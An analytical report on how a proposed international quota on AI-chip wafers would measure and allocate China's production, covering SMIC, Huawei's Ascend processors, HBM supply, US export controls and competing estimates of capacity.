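# SMIC and Chinese AI chip production under a global wafer quota

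## What a wafer quota would limit, and who makes China's AI chips

A wafer quota, which has been proposed but is not in force, would cap the number of silicon wafers that the world's chip factories may process into AI chips in a given period. It would divide that total among the producers. Large AI models need thousands of specialised processors to train and more to run, and only a handful of companies can manufacture them. Limiting production at the factory would therefore slow the growth of the world's AI computing power without anyone having to inspect data centres.

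China is the hardest country to fit into the quota scheme. Its largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes AI processors with less advanced equipment because foreign export rules deliberately keep it from getting the best. Other Chinese factories have owners who are hard to identify, and Beijing wants total output to grow several-fold. A share that is generous relative to China's current output could therefore be far too small for its planned output.

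### From blank wafer to finished processor

A blank wafer is a polished silicon disc, 300 mm across in a modern factory, or fab. The fab builds circuits on it in layers. Lithography prints a pattern with light, etching cuts the pattern into the surface, deposition adds material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers over several months. American export law calls this stage front-end fabrication and treats it as separate from assembly, packaging and testing, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The usual measure of a fab's size is the number of wafers it starts each month.

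Each generation of manufacturing process, or node, has a label in nanometres, such as 16 nm, 7 nm-class or 5 nm-class. The labels no longer measure a physical length, but a smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area, which allows more computing per chip. At 16 and 14 nm, the industry moved from flat transistors to raised, fin-shaped ones. The main threshold in US export rules is also at these nodes.

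Lithography largely determines how fine the circuits can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a wavelength of 193 nm, while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nm and can print much smaller features in a single exposure. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for export to China. A fab with only DUV machines can still reach 7 nm-class density, or even 5 nm-class, by splitting a dense layer into several coarser patterns and printing them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the chips cost more and more of them are defective.

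When the circuits are complete, the wafer is cut into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. One wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor, but only about 65 dies of 800 mm², the size of a large AI processor. Large dies also fail more often, because each has more area where a defect can land. If defects fall at random with a density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is e^(−*DA*). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield, or fraction of dies that work, is about 90% for the small die and 45% for the large one. The wafer then supplies about 29 good large dies, enough for 14 processors if the design puts two dies in each package. At twice the defect density, it supplies enough for only six such processors.

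Those figures are illustrative and were not measured at any Chinese fab, but the pattern holds in China. In *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper *Economic Observer*, a supply-chain source said that yields on small advanced chips were close to ideal but that large AI dies would need more time. Designers recover part of the loss by selling imperfect chips at a lower specification.

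The good dies go on to packaging, where machines mount one or more of them on a base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of memory chips stacked vertically so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A processor without HBM is of little use for large models, so a country with plenty of good dies can still be short of AI chips.

A wafer quota would apply at the start of this chain. Inspectors would count the wafers entering the production line but would not check the later steps. The same quota would produce more AI capacity if a fab raised its yield or a designer got more computing out of each square millimetre. The quota would not cover chips already in data centres.

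### The Chinese producers

Most of the companies that the Chinese press calls chipmakers own no factory. Huawei's Ascend line leads the market. The *Economic Observer*'s source expects it to take the largest share of domestic AI chip deliveries in 2027, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, with the rest spread among smaller firms. All of these companies design chips and have them made by foundries, which are fabs that manufacture to order, so a quota would limit the foundries.

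SMIC is the most important manufacturer. Using only DUV machines, it has made 7 nm-class processors for Huawei since at least 2023, when one was found in a Huawei phone. SMIC as a whole ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all its processes, most of them far older than an AI chip needs, so it doesn't show how many AI wafers SMIC makes, but it does show that the company has little spare capacity. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors in November that the company had slowed its engineering and research wafers to make room for urgent customer orders. An industry source told the *Economic Observer* that fabs normally reserve about 5% of capacity for such work.

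Hua Hong, the second large foundry, specialises in power-management chips, microcontrollers and flash memory. It matters here because its sister company Shanghai Huali, whose results it now consolidates, was starting 7 nm-class production on a small scale, according to reports in 2026. Hua Hong also has no spare capacity. Its chairman, Bai Peng, said that on average it had to leave at least half of its orders unfilled.

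Press reports since 2022 have described a group of chip factories in southern China that Huawei is said to have built, financed or directed, often under other names. The best known is PengXinWei in Shenzhen, which the US government blacklisted in December 2022. Dongguan Guangmao is another. Negotiators would have to establish that a given plant makes AI chips, and for whom, before they could assign it a quota. SMIC mostly doesn't pose this problem because it is a listed company with published accounts.

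For memory, Chinese AI chip production depends on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of the ordinary memory chips that are stacked to make HBM. Three foreign companies dominate HBM. Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have already booked nearly all of those three companies' 2027 supply of HBM3E, the current generation, according to Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted in the *Economic Observer*. Lin considers HBM the tightest point in the supply chain, ahead of advanced processes, and expects Chinese chip designers to rely more on CXMT.

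### How export controls hold production down

The first measures targeted individual companies. In 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The next year, it barred foundries that use American technology from making Huawei's chips, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. The United States added SMIC to the list in December 2020.

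In October 2022 the US shifted its export controls from targeting particular companies to targeting capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making logic chips at 16/14 nm and below. Nvidia stayed within the chip thresholds by selling slightly weakened products. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those thresholds and extended the equipment controls. Japan and the Netherlands also added restrictions in 2023, and the Dutch ones covered the more advanced DUV machines. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the equipment controls again and added controls on HBM.

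That left the foreign foundries. In late 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei Ascend processor, although Huawei had been barred from using TSMC for four years. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the following January, required foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below was a restricted data-centre processor unless shown otherwise. A Chinese designer could ask the bureau to classify its chip in advance, or have the foundry or an approved packaging company certify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Phone processors passed easily, and the *Economic Observer* reports that many makers of car and server chips adjusted their designs to stay under the limit.

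Some US decisions in 2026 eased or delayed controls. In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a case-by-case route for selling some American AI chips to China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. This sets an explicit numerical ratio between the two countries, but it limits what China may buy rather than what it may make. *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma* (Li, 2026) reports that in June Washington held off adding the AI company DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other entities to the Entity List while it tried to contain tensions with Beijing.

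The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, tightened the controls instead. Most of it concerns data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. These centres now need a licence above a threshold that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at roughly 760 H100s. The rule also withdraws the transistor-count certificate from designers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. They have lost the route that needed no approval from Washington, but they can still obtain a classification in advance, or the foundry can apply for a licence for each chip. The stated purpose is to give the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced production in third countries.

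The foundries reacted within days. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (Park, 2026) cites Financial Times and Reuters reports that Samsung had told Chinese customers it was suspending some shipments until licences arrived, and that TSMC had stopped the affected orders at 16 nm and below. The Financial Times named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's parent ByteDance among Samsung's customers. Nobody has published the volume involved, and it may be modest. Some Chinese designers that already held a classification said their production was continuing as normal, and mainland customers' share of TSMC's revenue had already fallen from 8% to 5% in a year.

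Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese AI model developers and help domestic chip designers, fabs and equipment makers. But the domestic fabs have almost no room for the stopped orders. Lin told the *Economic Observer* that customers had already taken nearly all the advanced capacity on the mainland for the first half of 2027, and that real additions would come only in the second half. Zhao put delivery times for sought-after equipment at 16 to 24 months, and longer for the scarcest. Moving a design to another foundry also takes months of rework, because each foundry has its own design rules. The limits on renting computing abroad add to demand at home. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* cites a brokerage report that leading Chinese model developers intend to adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster.

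A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson responded on 17 November, accusing Washington of having "abused export controls" and of departing from a consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to the English version in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson asked for a return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but did not specify any or mention limits on production.

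The rule affects what a quota would count because it moves production of Chinese-designed chips from Taiwan to China. That can raise China's share of the world's advanced wafers even if its companies gain no computing power. Much of the returning work is for phones, cars and optical equipment, which a quota on AI chips would not cover. But those chips compete with AI chips for the same production lines, so inspectors would have to tell AI wafers from phone wafers inside one factory.

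### What has been proposed

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. The agreement would mainly limit how chips are used. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²² upwards. To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production onwards, and forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) outside a monitored site. The tracking assumes that factories will keep making AI chips, and is meant to stop anyone smuggling new ones out of the monitoring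 regime.

A companion paper from the same institute, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), includes a strict output ceiling as one of several options. It lists fab inspections that could check compliance with "a maximum number of chips", and it also sketches a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. The paper rates technical readiness for verifying a fab shutdown as high, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way, since satellites and electricity meters can show that a plant is idle. It rates readiness for inspecting a working fab as only medium, meaning that this still needs significant effort. A quota would be harder to verify than a shutdown because it lets fabs keep running and so depends on these inspections.

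*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two, the draft by Scher and colleagues and a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. "Cap" may be too strong a word for the rule in the Scher draft, which, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, requires a halt at any fab that the coalition cannot track. In China, such a rule would probably affect the Huawei-linked plants first.

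Koopmanschap and Barten consider control over new chips feasible today because so few companies supply them: TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make HBM, and only ASML makes EUV machines. That argument is much weaker for China, because SMIC does not depend on TSMC or EUV, and CXMT is trying to become a domestic source of HBM. Their point that advanced fabs are too large and complex to run in secret still applies, but it helps only once inspectors know which visible fabs to count.

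No known proposal gives China a numerical share. Barnett and colleagues discuss a maximum without dividing it among countries. The comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten records whether a plan contains a cap, but not its size or how it is divided. The agreement set out by Scher and colleagues includes a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in a single room, but no production figure for either China or the United States.

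## Four ways to measure China's share

Negotiators could measure China's share of AI chip production by the wafers its factories could process, the wafers they actually use for AI chips, the finished chips, or the computing power of those chips. The results differ widely. Between Huawei and Nvidia alone, the largest AI chip designers in China and the United States, Huawei accounts for about 26% of the wafers in 2026, 20% of the chips and 4% of the computing power.

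### What each measure counts

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a factory's equipment could process if fully used. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates that SMIC's lines at 7 nm and below will have a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's Ascend processors need at most 20,000 of those. The rest can go to phone processors and other products, but the lines could switch to AI chips, so China could argue that its quota baseline should include all 60,000. To calculate China's share, negotiators would need a matching count for TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whose advanced lines also make phone and computer processors.

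The number of wafers used for AI chips is the measure closest to what a wafer quota would limit. SMIC does not publish this number, so outsiders have to infer it from estimates of finished chips and yields.

Finished chips are processors that have been packaged with their memory. A count of them must specify whether it means packages or dies, because many large AI processors now hold two dies. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. *Methodology*, the documentation for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of chip sales, explains that he was counting dies and that the number of packages was three million. If a treaty mistakenly counted Huawei's packages against Nvidia's dies, Huawei's share for 2026 would fall from 20% to 11%. Counting Huawei's dies against Nvidia's packages would raise it to 34%.

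Measuring share by computing power weights each chip by its performance. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch compares 16-bit rates instead.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's model of 2026 output gives median estimates of 1.5 million Ascend processors for Huawei and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. In computing power, the estimates are 0.88 million H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By these estimates, Huawei produces about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's computing power reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

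Epoch built the Huawei estimate from the supply of memory, which it considers the scarcest input. It worked out how many processors each source of memory could support:

| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
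| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two versions of the 950 use the same computing die. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, where slow memory reduces performance less, and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

The number of 910Cs depends on several assumptions. Epoch starts with the about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before US controls took effect, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory used in roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for a fifth of the packages failing. The remaining memory is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch estimates that smuggled HBM used in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

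The smuggling estimates are the weakest part. Epoch looked at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply the trade, counted their above-normal revenue as smuggling, and converted it into gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative". The total of 1.5 million has better support, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. But both that number and the 750,000 units of the 950PR come from reports of Huawei's plans, so the agreement doesn't confirm what the factories produced.

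A 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s provide 0.54 million of the total H100-equivalents. The remaining 0.34 million must come from the 430,000 910Cs, at about 0.79 each, so the newer 950 counts for less than the older 910C. Huawei reduced the two dies in each package from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², probably because smaller dies give a better yield.

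These are peak figures, and real performance may be lower. DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, Huawei's total would fall to 0.8 million. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which leaves more of each chip idle.

Huawei's share is slightly larger when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, than by arithmetic. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training, which needs enormous amounts of arithmetic. When a model answers users, the limit is often memory bandwidth. The bandwidths that Epoch lists for the three Ascend types, combined with its estimate of Nvidia's total, give Huawei about 5% of the two companies' memory bandwidth in 2026.

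China's share falls if the comparison includes more foreign companies and rises if it includes more Chinese ones. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Huawei 132,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4.3% of the combined total for Huawei and Nvidia but only 2.9% if Google, AMD and Amazon are included. Google's share has grown since then, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's processors at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch also attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production to Huawei, so the country's total would be nearer 1.1 million than 0.88 million.

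China also holds more computing power than it makes, because it buys foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including what China produced itself. A production quota would not count the imported chips towards China's share.

### From wafers to computing power

To work back from chips to wafers, one needs the number of dies on a wafer and the fraction that work. A standard approximation for the number of dies is

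*N* = π*d*² / (4*A*) − π*d* / √(2*A*)

where *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *A* is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. On a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 80 dies of 665 mm² for the 910C and 143 dies of 400 mm² for the 950. For Nvidia, assume two dies of 800 mm² in each processor, which gives about 65 per wafer.

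Now suppose 20% of SMIC's 910C dies work. A wafer supplies 16 good dies, enough for eight processors. In the defect model *e*^(−*DA*), a 20% yield on a 6.65 cm² die implies a defect density of ln 5 / 6.65, or 0.24 defects per cm². At the same density, 38% of the smaller 950 dies work, so a wafer supplies 54 good dies, enough for 27 processors. If 70% of Nvidia's dies work, each of its wafers supplies 45 good dies, enough for between 22 and 23 processors.

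At those rates, 430,000 910Cs take about 53,000 wafers and 1.07 million 950s take about 39,000. Huawei's total for the year is 93,000 wafers, which differs from the sum of those figures because of rounding. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips take 260,000 wafers.

| Measure, 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers used | 93,000 | 260,000 | 26% |
| Finished chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 20% |
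| H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 4% |

The average Huawei wafer provides about 9.5 H100-equivalents and the average Nvidia wafer about 88. Yield explains only part of this ninefold difference. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips also fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as SMIC's best process. Nvidia's designs and faster clock speeds widen the gap further.

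The wafer figures depend heavily on the assumed yields. Huawei's share of wafers changes as follows, with the yield on the 950 adjusted to match each defect density:

| Yield of 910C dies | Nvidia yield 50% | Nvidia yield 70% | Nvidia yield 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 39% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 40% | 13% | 17% | 21% |

Lower Chinese yields increase China's share when it is measured in wafers, because SMIC has to process more wafers to make the same number of chips. Basing quotas on past wafer use would therefore give China a larger quota for being inefficient. If negotiators estimated that use from chip sales, SMIC would also have a reason to understate its yields.

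A yield of 20% is plausible but far from certain. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size by supposing that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor work. At the same defect density, about 18% of 910C dies would work. However, SMIC makes the 950 on a newer version of its process, N+3, which may have more defects. If its defect density were twice as high, a wafer would supply only ten 950s and Huawei's share of wafers would rise to 38%.

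Other simplifications matter less. Defects tend to cluster. Accounting for this would lower the 950's yield to about 33% if the 910C's yield stayed at 20%, but would add only about one percentage point to Huawei's share. The calculation assumes that every good die ends up in a working processor. If Huawei alone lost a fifth of its processors in packaging, its share would be 31%. Selling partly defective dies at a lower specification would reduce the number of wafers needed. The calculation also leaves out the separate input and output dies in Nvidia's newest processors.

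### Why memory limits the number of finished chips

Huawei's 93,000 wafers amount to fewer than 8,000 a month, about 13% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC. SMIC has little idle equipment, but most of its advanced lines could be making chips other than Huawei's AI processors. If SMIC was willing to prioritize AI chips over other orders, then logic wafers were not the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026.

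High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was in shorter supply than logic dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends that year, including those with dies from TSMC, because it could not get enough HBM. For 2026, they calculated that the available logic dies could support more than 5 million 910Cs, but Chinese-made HBM would be enough for about 300,000 at most.

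Huawei has partly avoided this limit by using other memory. Half of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch's model contain no HBM. This raises the number of chips, but the 950PR has only 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it suits fewer tasks. A count of finished chips would not show this difference, and neither would a count of H100-equivalents, because the two chips share the same computing die.

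CXMT's attempts to make HBM show why the shortage persists. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun producing HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, sources in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. At those rates, CXMT would need to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

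CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months, because its customers had few alternatives. Reuters also reported that HBM bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

Epoch's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM looks optimistic. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If none of those 240,000 processors appeared in 2026, Huawei's share of chips would fall from 20% to about 18%, and its computing power would drop by roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents.

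While memory is the tighter limit, a quota on logic wafers could cut SMIC's AI production without reducing the number of finished processors, because SMIC would make fewer dies that have to wait for memory. If SMIC had stockpiled unused dies before the quota began, the number of finished processors could later rise as new HBM became available, without using any of the quota.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether memory wafers count. Epoch cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, nearly four times the number of logic wafers calculated here for Huawei. Including memory wafers would change every country's share, and South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based, would become one of the largest producers under the quota.

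### Foreign dies and memory in Huawei's output

Counting finished chips also overstates what China can make by itself. The 910C, Huawei's leading processor in 2025, used TSMC dies and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies. At a yield of 20%, SMIC would have needed about 180,000 wafers to make that many, nearly twice what Huawei's entire 2026 output requires.

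Those dies could have supplied nearly every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Making these chips would have taken at most about 2.2 million dies, or about 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC supplied some of the dies, so part of the foreign stock was left over.

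The memory also came from abroad. Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million HBM stacks to Samsung, which shipped 7 million of them in the month between Washington's announcement of controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A baseline using chips finished in 2025 would therefore credit China with two stockpiles that it cannot easily replace.

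The same problem affects 2026, though less severely. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up its remaining foreign dies and HBM during the year. If all 430,000 910Cs contained TSMC dies, SMIC would have processed about 39,000 wafers for Huawei, and the Chinese share of wafers would be 13% instead of 26%. The true figure probably lies between the two, but nobody outside the companies knows how many foreign dies remained.

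A stricter count would include only processors with both a Chinese die and Chinese memory. If CXMT supplied all the memory for the 950PR, 990,000 units in Epoch's model would qualify. They represent about 12% of the two companies' wafers, 14% of their chips and 2% of their computing power. The wafer share is now smaller than the chip share because Nvidia's processors are much larger than the 950, so TSMC gets fewer of them from each wafer than SMIC gets 950s.

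### Which unit each side would prefer

China would probably oppose a baseline measured in computing power, since that gives it by far the smallest share under every assumption used here. Its choice between wafers and chips is less obvious. Its share is larger in wafers if yields are poor and SMIC made most of the dies, but larger in chips if yields are better than expected or foreign dies are excluded. Installed capacity may suit China best because it would count lines that now make phone processors, although TSMC could ask for the same treatment.

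The United States has the opposite interest in the baseline. The unit used to calculate the shares matters as much as the unit used for the cap. If negotiators capped the two companies' wafers at the 2026 total of 353,000 but allocated them by each company's share of computing power, Huawei would receive about 13,000 wafers, one-seventh of what it uses. If they instead capped total computing power but allocated it by each company's share of wafers, Huawei would be entitled to 6.3 million H100-equivalents, seven times its output.

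The preferences could change once the quota is in force. Under a cap on wafers, SMIC has the most to gain from better yields. If its yield on 910C-sized dies rose from 20% to 40%, the number of 950s per wafer would rise by about half, from 27 to 41. Nvidia's assumed yield of 70% leaves much less room for improvement. But Nvidia can move to denser processes that SMIC cannot reach without EUV machines, and Epoch expects the gap in performance per chip to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. China's share of computing power could therefore fall even if it kept its full share of wafers.

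A cap on computing power would prevent that, because Nvidia would have to make fewer chips as each one improved. This gives Beijing a reason to accept such a cap, provided its share isn't based on its 2026 computing output. Washington may prefer a cap on wafers for the same reason, even though it would give China a larger starting share. A cap on finished chips would suit neither side well, because both could evade it by putting more silicon into each package.

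## How Chinese 7 nm- and 5 nm-class capacity is estimated

Published estimates of China's capacity at 7 nm and below in 2025 and 2026 range from fewer than 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and one calculation based on lithography machines is far higher. A baseline at the top of that range would give China at least three times the quota of a baseline at the bottom. The estimates differ partly because analysts have counted different things and partly because they disagree about how much capacity SMIC has built.

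### The main estimates

The most detailed figures for SMIC come from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues estimated its capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 for 2026, and forecast 80,000 for 2027. Two years earlier, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) had estimated in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that SMIC's first 7 nm fab could reach 30,000 wafers a month.

The lowest wafer figure comes from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Its sources put national output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* gives the same number and describes it as monthly wafer starts. It also quotes figures from the bank UBS, which it interprets as covering every process from 28 nm down.

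Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres calculated how many wafers China's imported lithography machines could print in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

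The US government gave its estimate in chips rather than wafers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend processors that year.

| Origin | Date | Wafers a month | What the figure counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Ahmad and Xie | September 2023 | 30,000 | SMIC's first 7 nm fab, once full | Lithography machines |
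| CSIS's sources | Early 2025 | 50,000 | SMIC's 7 nm target for the end of 2025 | Interviews |
| US government | June 2025 | About 2,000 (from 200,000 chips a year) | Huawei's Ascend processors in 2025 | Unpublished |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | Industry model |
| UBS | Early 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | "Advanced" Chinese fabs, probably capacity added each year | Industry discussions |
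| Nikkei's sources | February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 | China's output at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm level | Interviews |
| American Enterprise Institute | April 2026 | Several million a year | What 90 imported machines could print | Lithography machines |

The UBS figures probably describe capacity added each year, not existing capacity. The note refers to "combined capacity expansion" and mentions a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Additions in 2025 and 2026 would supply 80,000 to 110,000 of that, and the rest could come from older lines and from 2027. If the figures were totals, China would have to add around 100,000 wafers a month in 2027 alone to reach the target. Tom's Hardware reads them as existing capacity and concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must produce considerably less than 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, but the UBS note doesn't put a ceiling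 on SMIC's 7 nm capacity.

The government's figure of 200,000 processors is far below the 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. They call the lower number "significantly off the mark", because SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with less than a tenth of its advanced capacity. Much of the gap would disappear if Kessler had left out processors with dies from TSMC. The American Enterprise Institute attributes most of Huawei's 2025 shipments to its stockpile of those dies, which leaves fewer than 400,000 processors with dies from SMIC. The estimates of SMIC's output would still differ, because 200,000 two-die processors contain only 400,000 dies, and Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million in 2025, many of which would go unused until memory was available.

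### Counting lithography machines

Every advanced wafer has to pass through a lithography machine dozens of times, and nearly all the suitable machines in China came from ASML. Analysts can therefore estimate a fab's capacity from the number of machines in it:

wafers per month = machines × passes per hour × hours per month ÷ passes per wafer

The relevant machines are immersion scanners, the most capable kind of DUV machine, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. Patel, Ahmad and Xie had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would contain 15 of them by mid-2024. They halved ASML's rating for its newest model, 330 passes an hour, to 165 because they assumed SMIC used older models and exposed each layer for longer. They also assumed each wafer needed 60 passes on these machines, although they considered only about 40 layers critical. With 730 hours in a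 month, the formula gives 30,000 wafers.

Each scanner then supports about 2,000 wafers a month. This estimate assumes no downtime for maintenance, which partly offsets the caution in the other assumptions. If a scanner stood idle a fifth of the time and each wafer took 80 passes, the figure would fall to 1,200.

Fedasiuk and Torres applied similar reasoning to a whole year's imports. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its sales of these machines, so China probably received about 90. Fedasiuk and Torres put the maximum at 2.4 million passes per scanner per year, or 275 an hour without a break. At 100 passes per wafer, 90 scanners could print about 2.2 million wafers a year, or 180,000 a month. Their own figure of "several million" wafers requires fewer than 100 passes per wafer.

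One type of machine sets this limit. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's production at 1% to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry, and they don't suggest that China is near the limit. They give Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies, which would take about 100,000 wafers at 16 good dies per wafer.

In October 2026 a larger count appeared, from the Center for Technology & Statecraft, which found that Chinese chipmakers had acquired 343 immersion scanners (Shilov 2026, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), the count covers deliveries since 2012 and includes 270 ASML NXT:1980i machines and 28 newer models. TSMC first ramped up its 7 nm process on the 1980i, which can align successive passes to within 2.5 nm, making multiple patterning practical.

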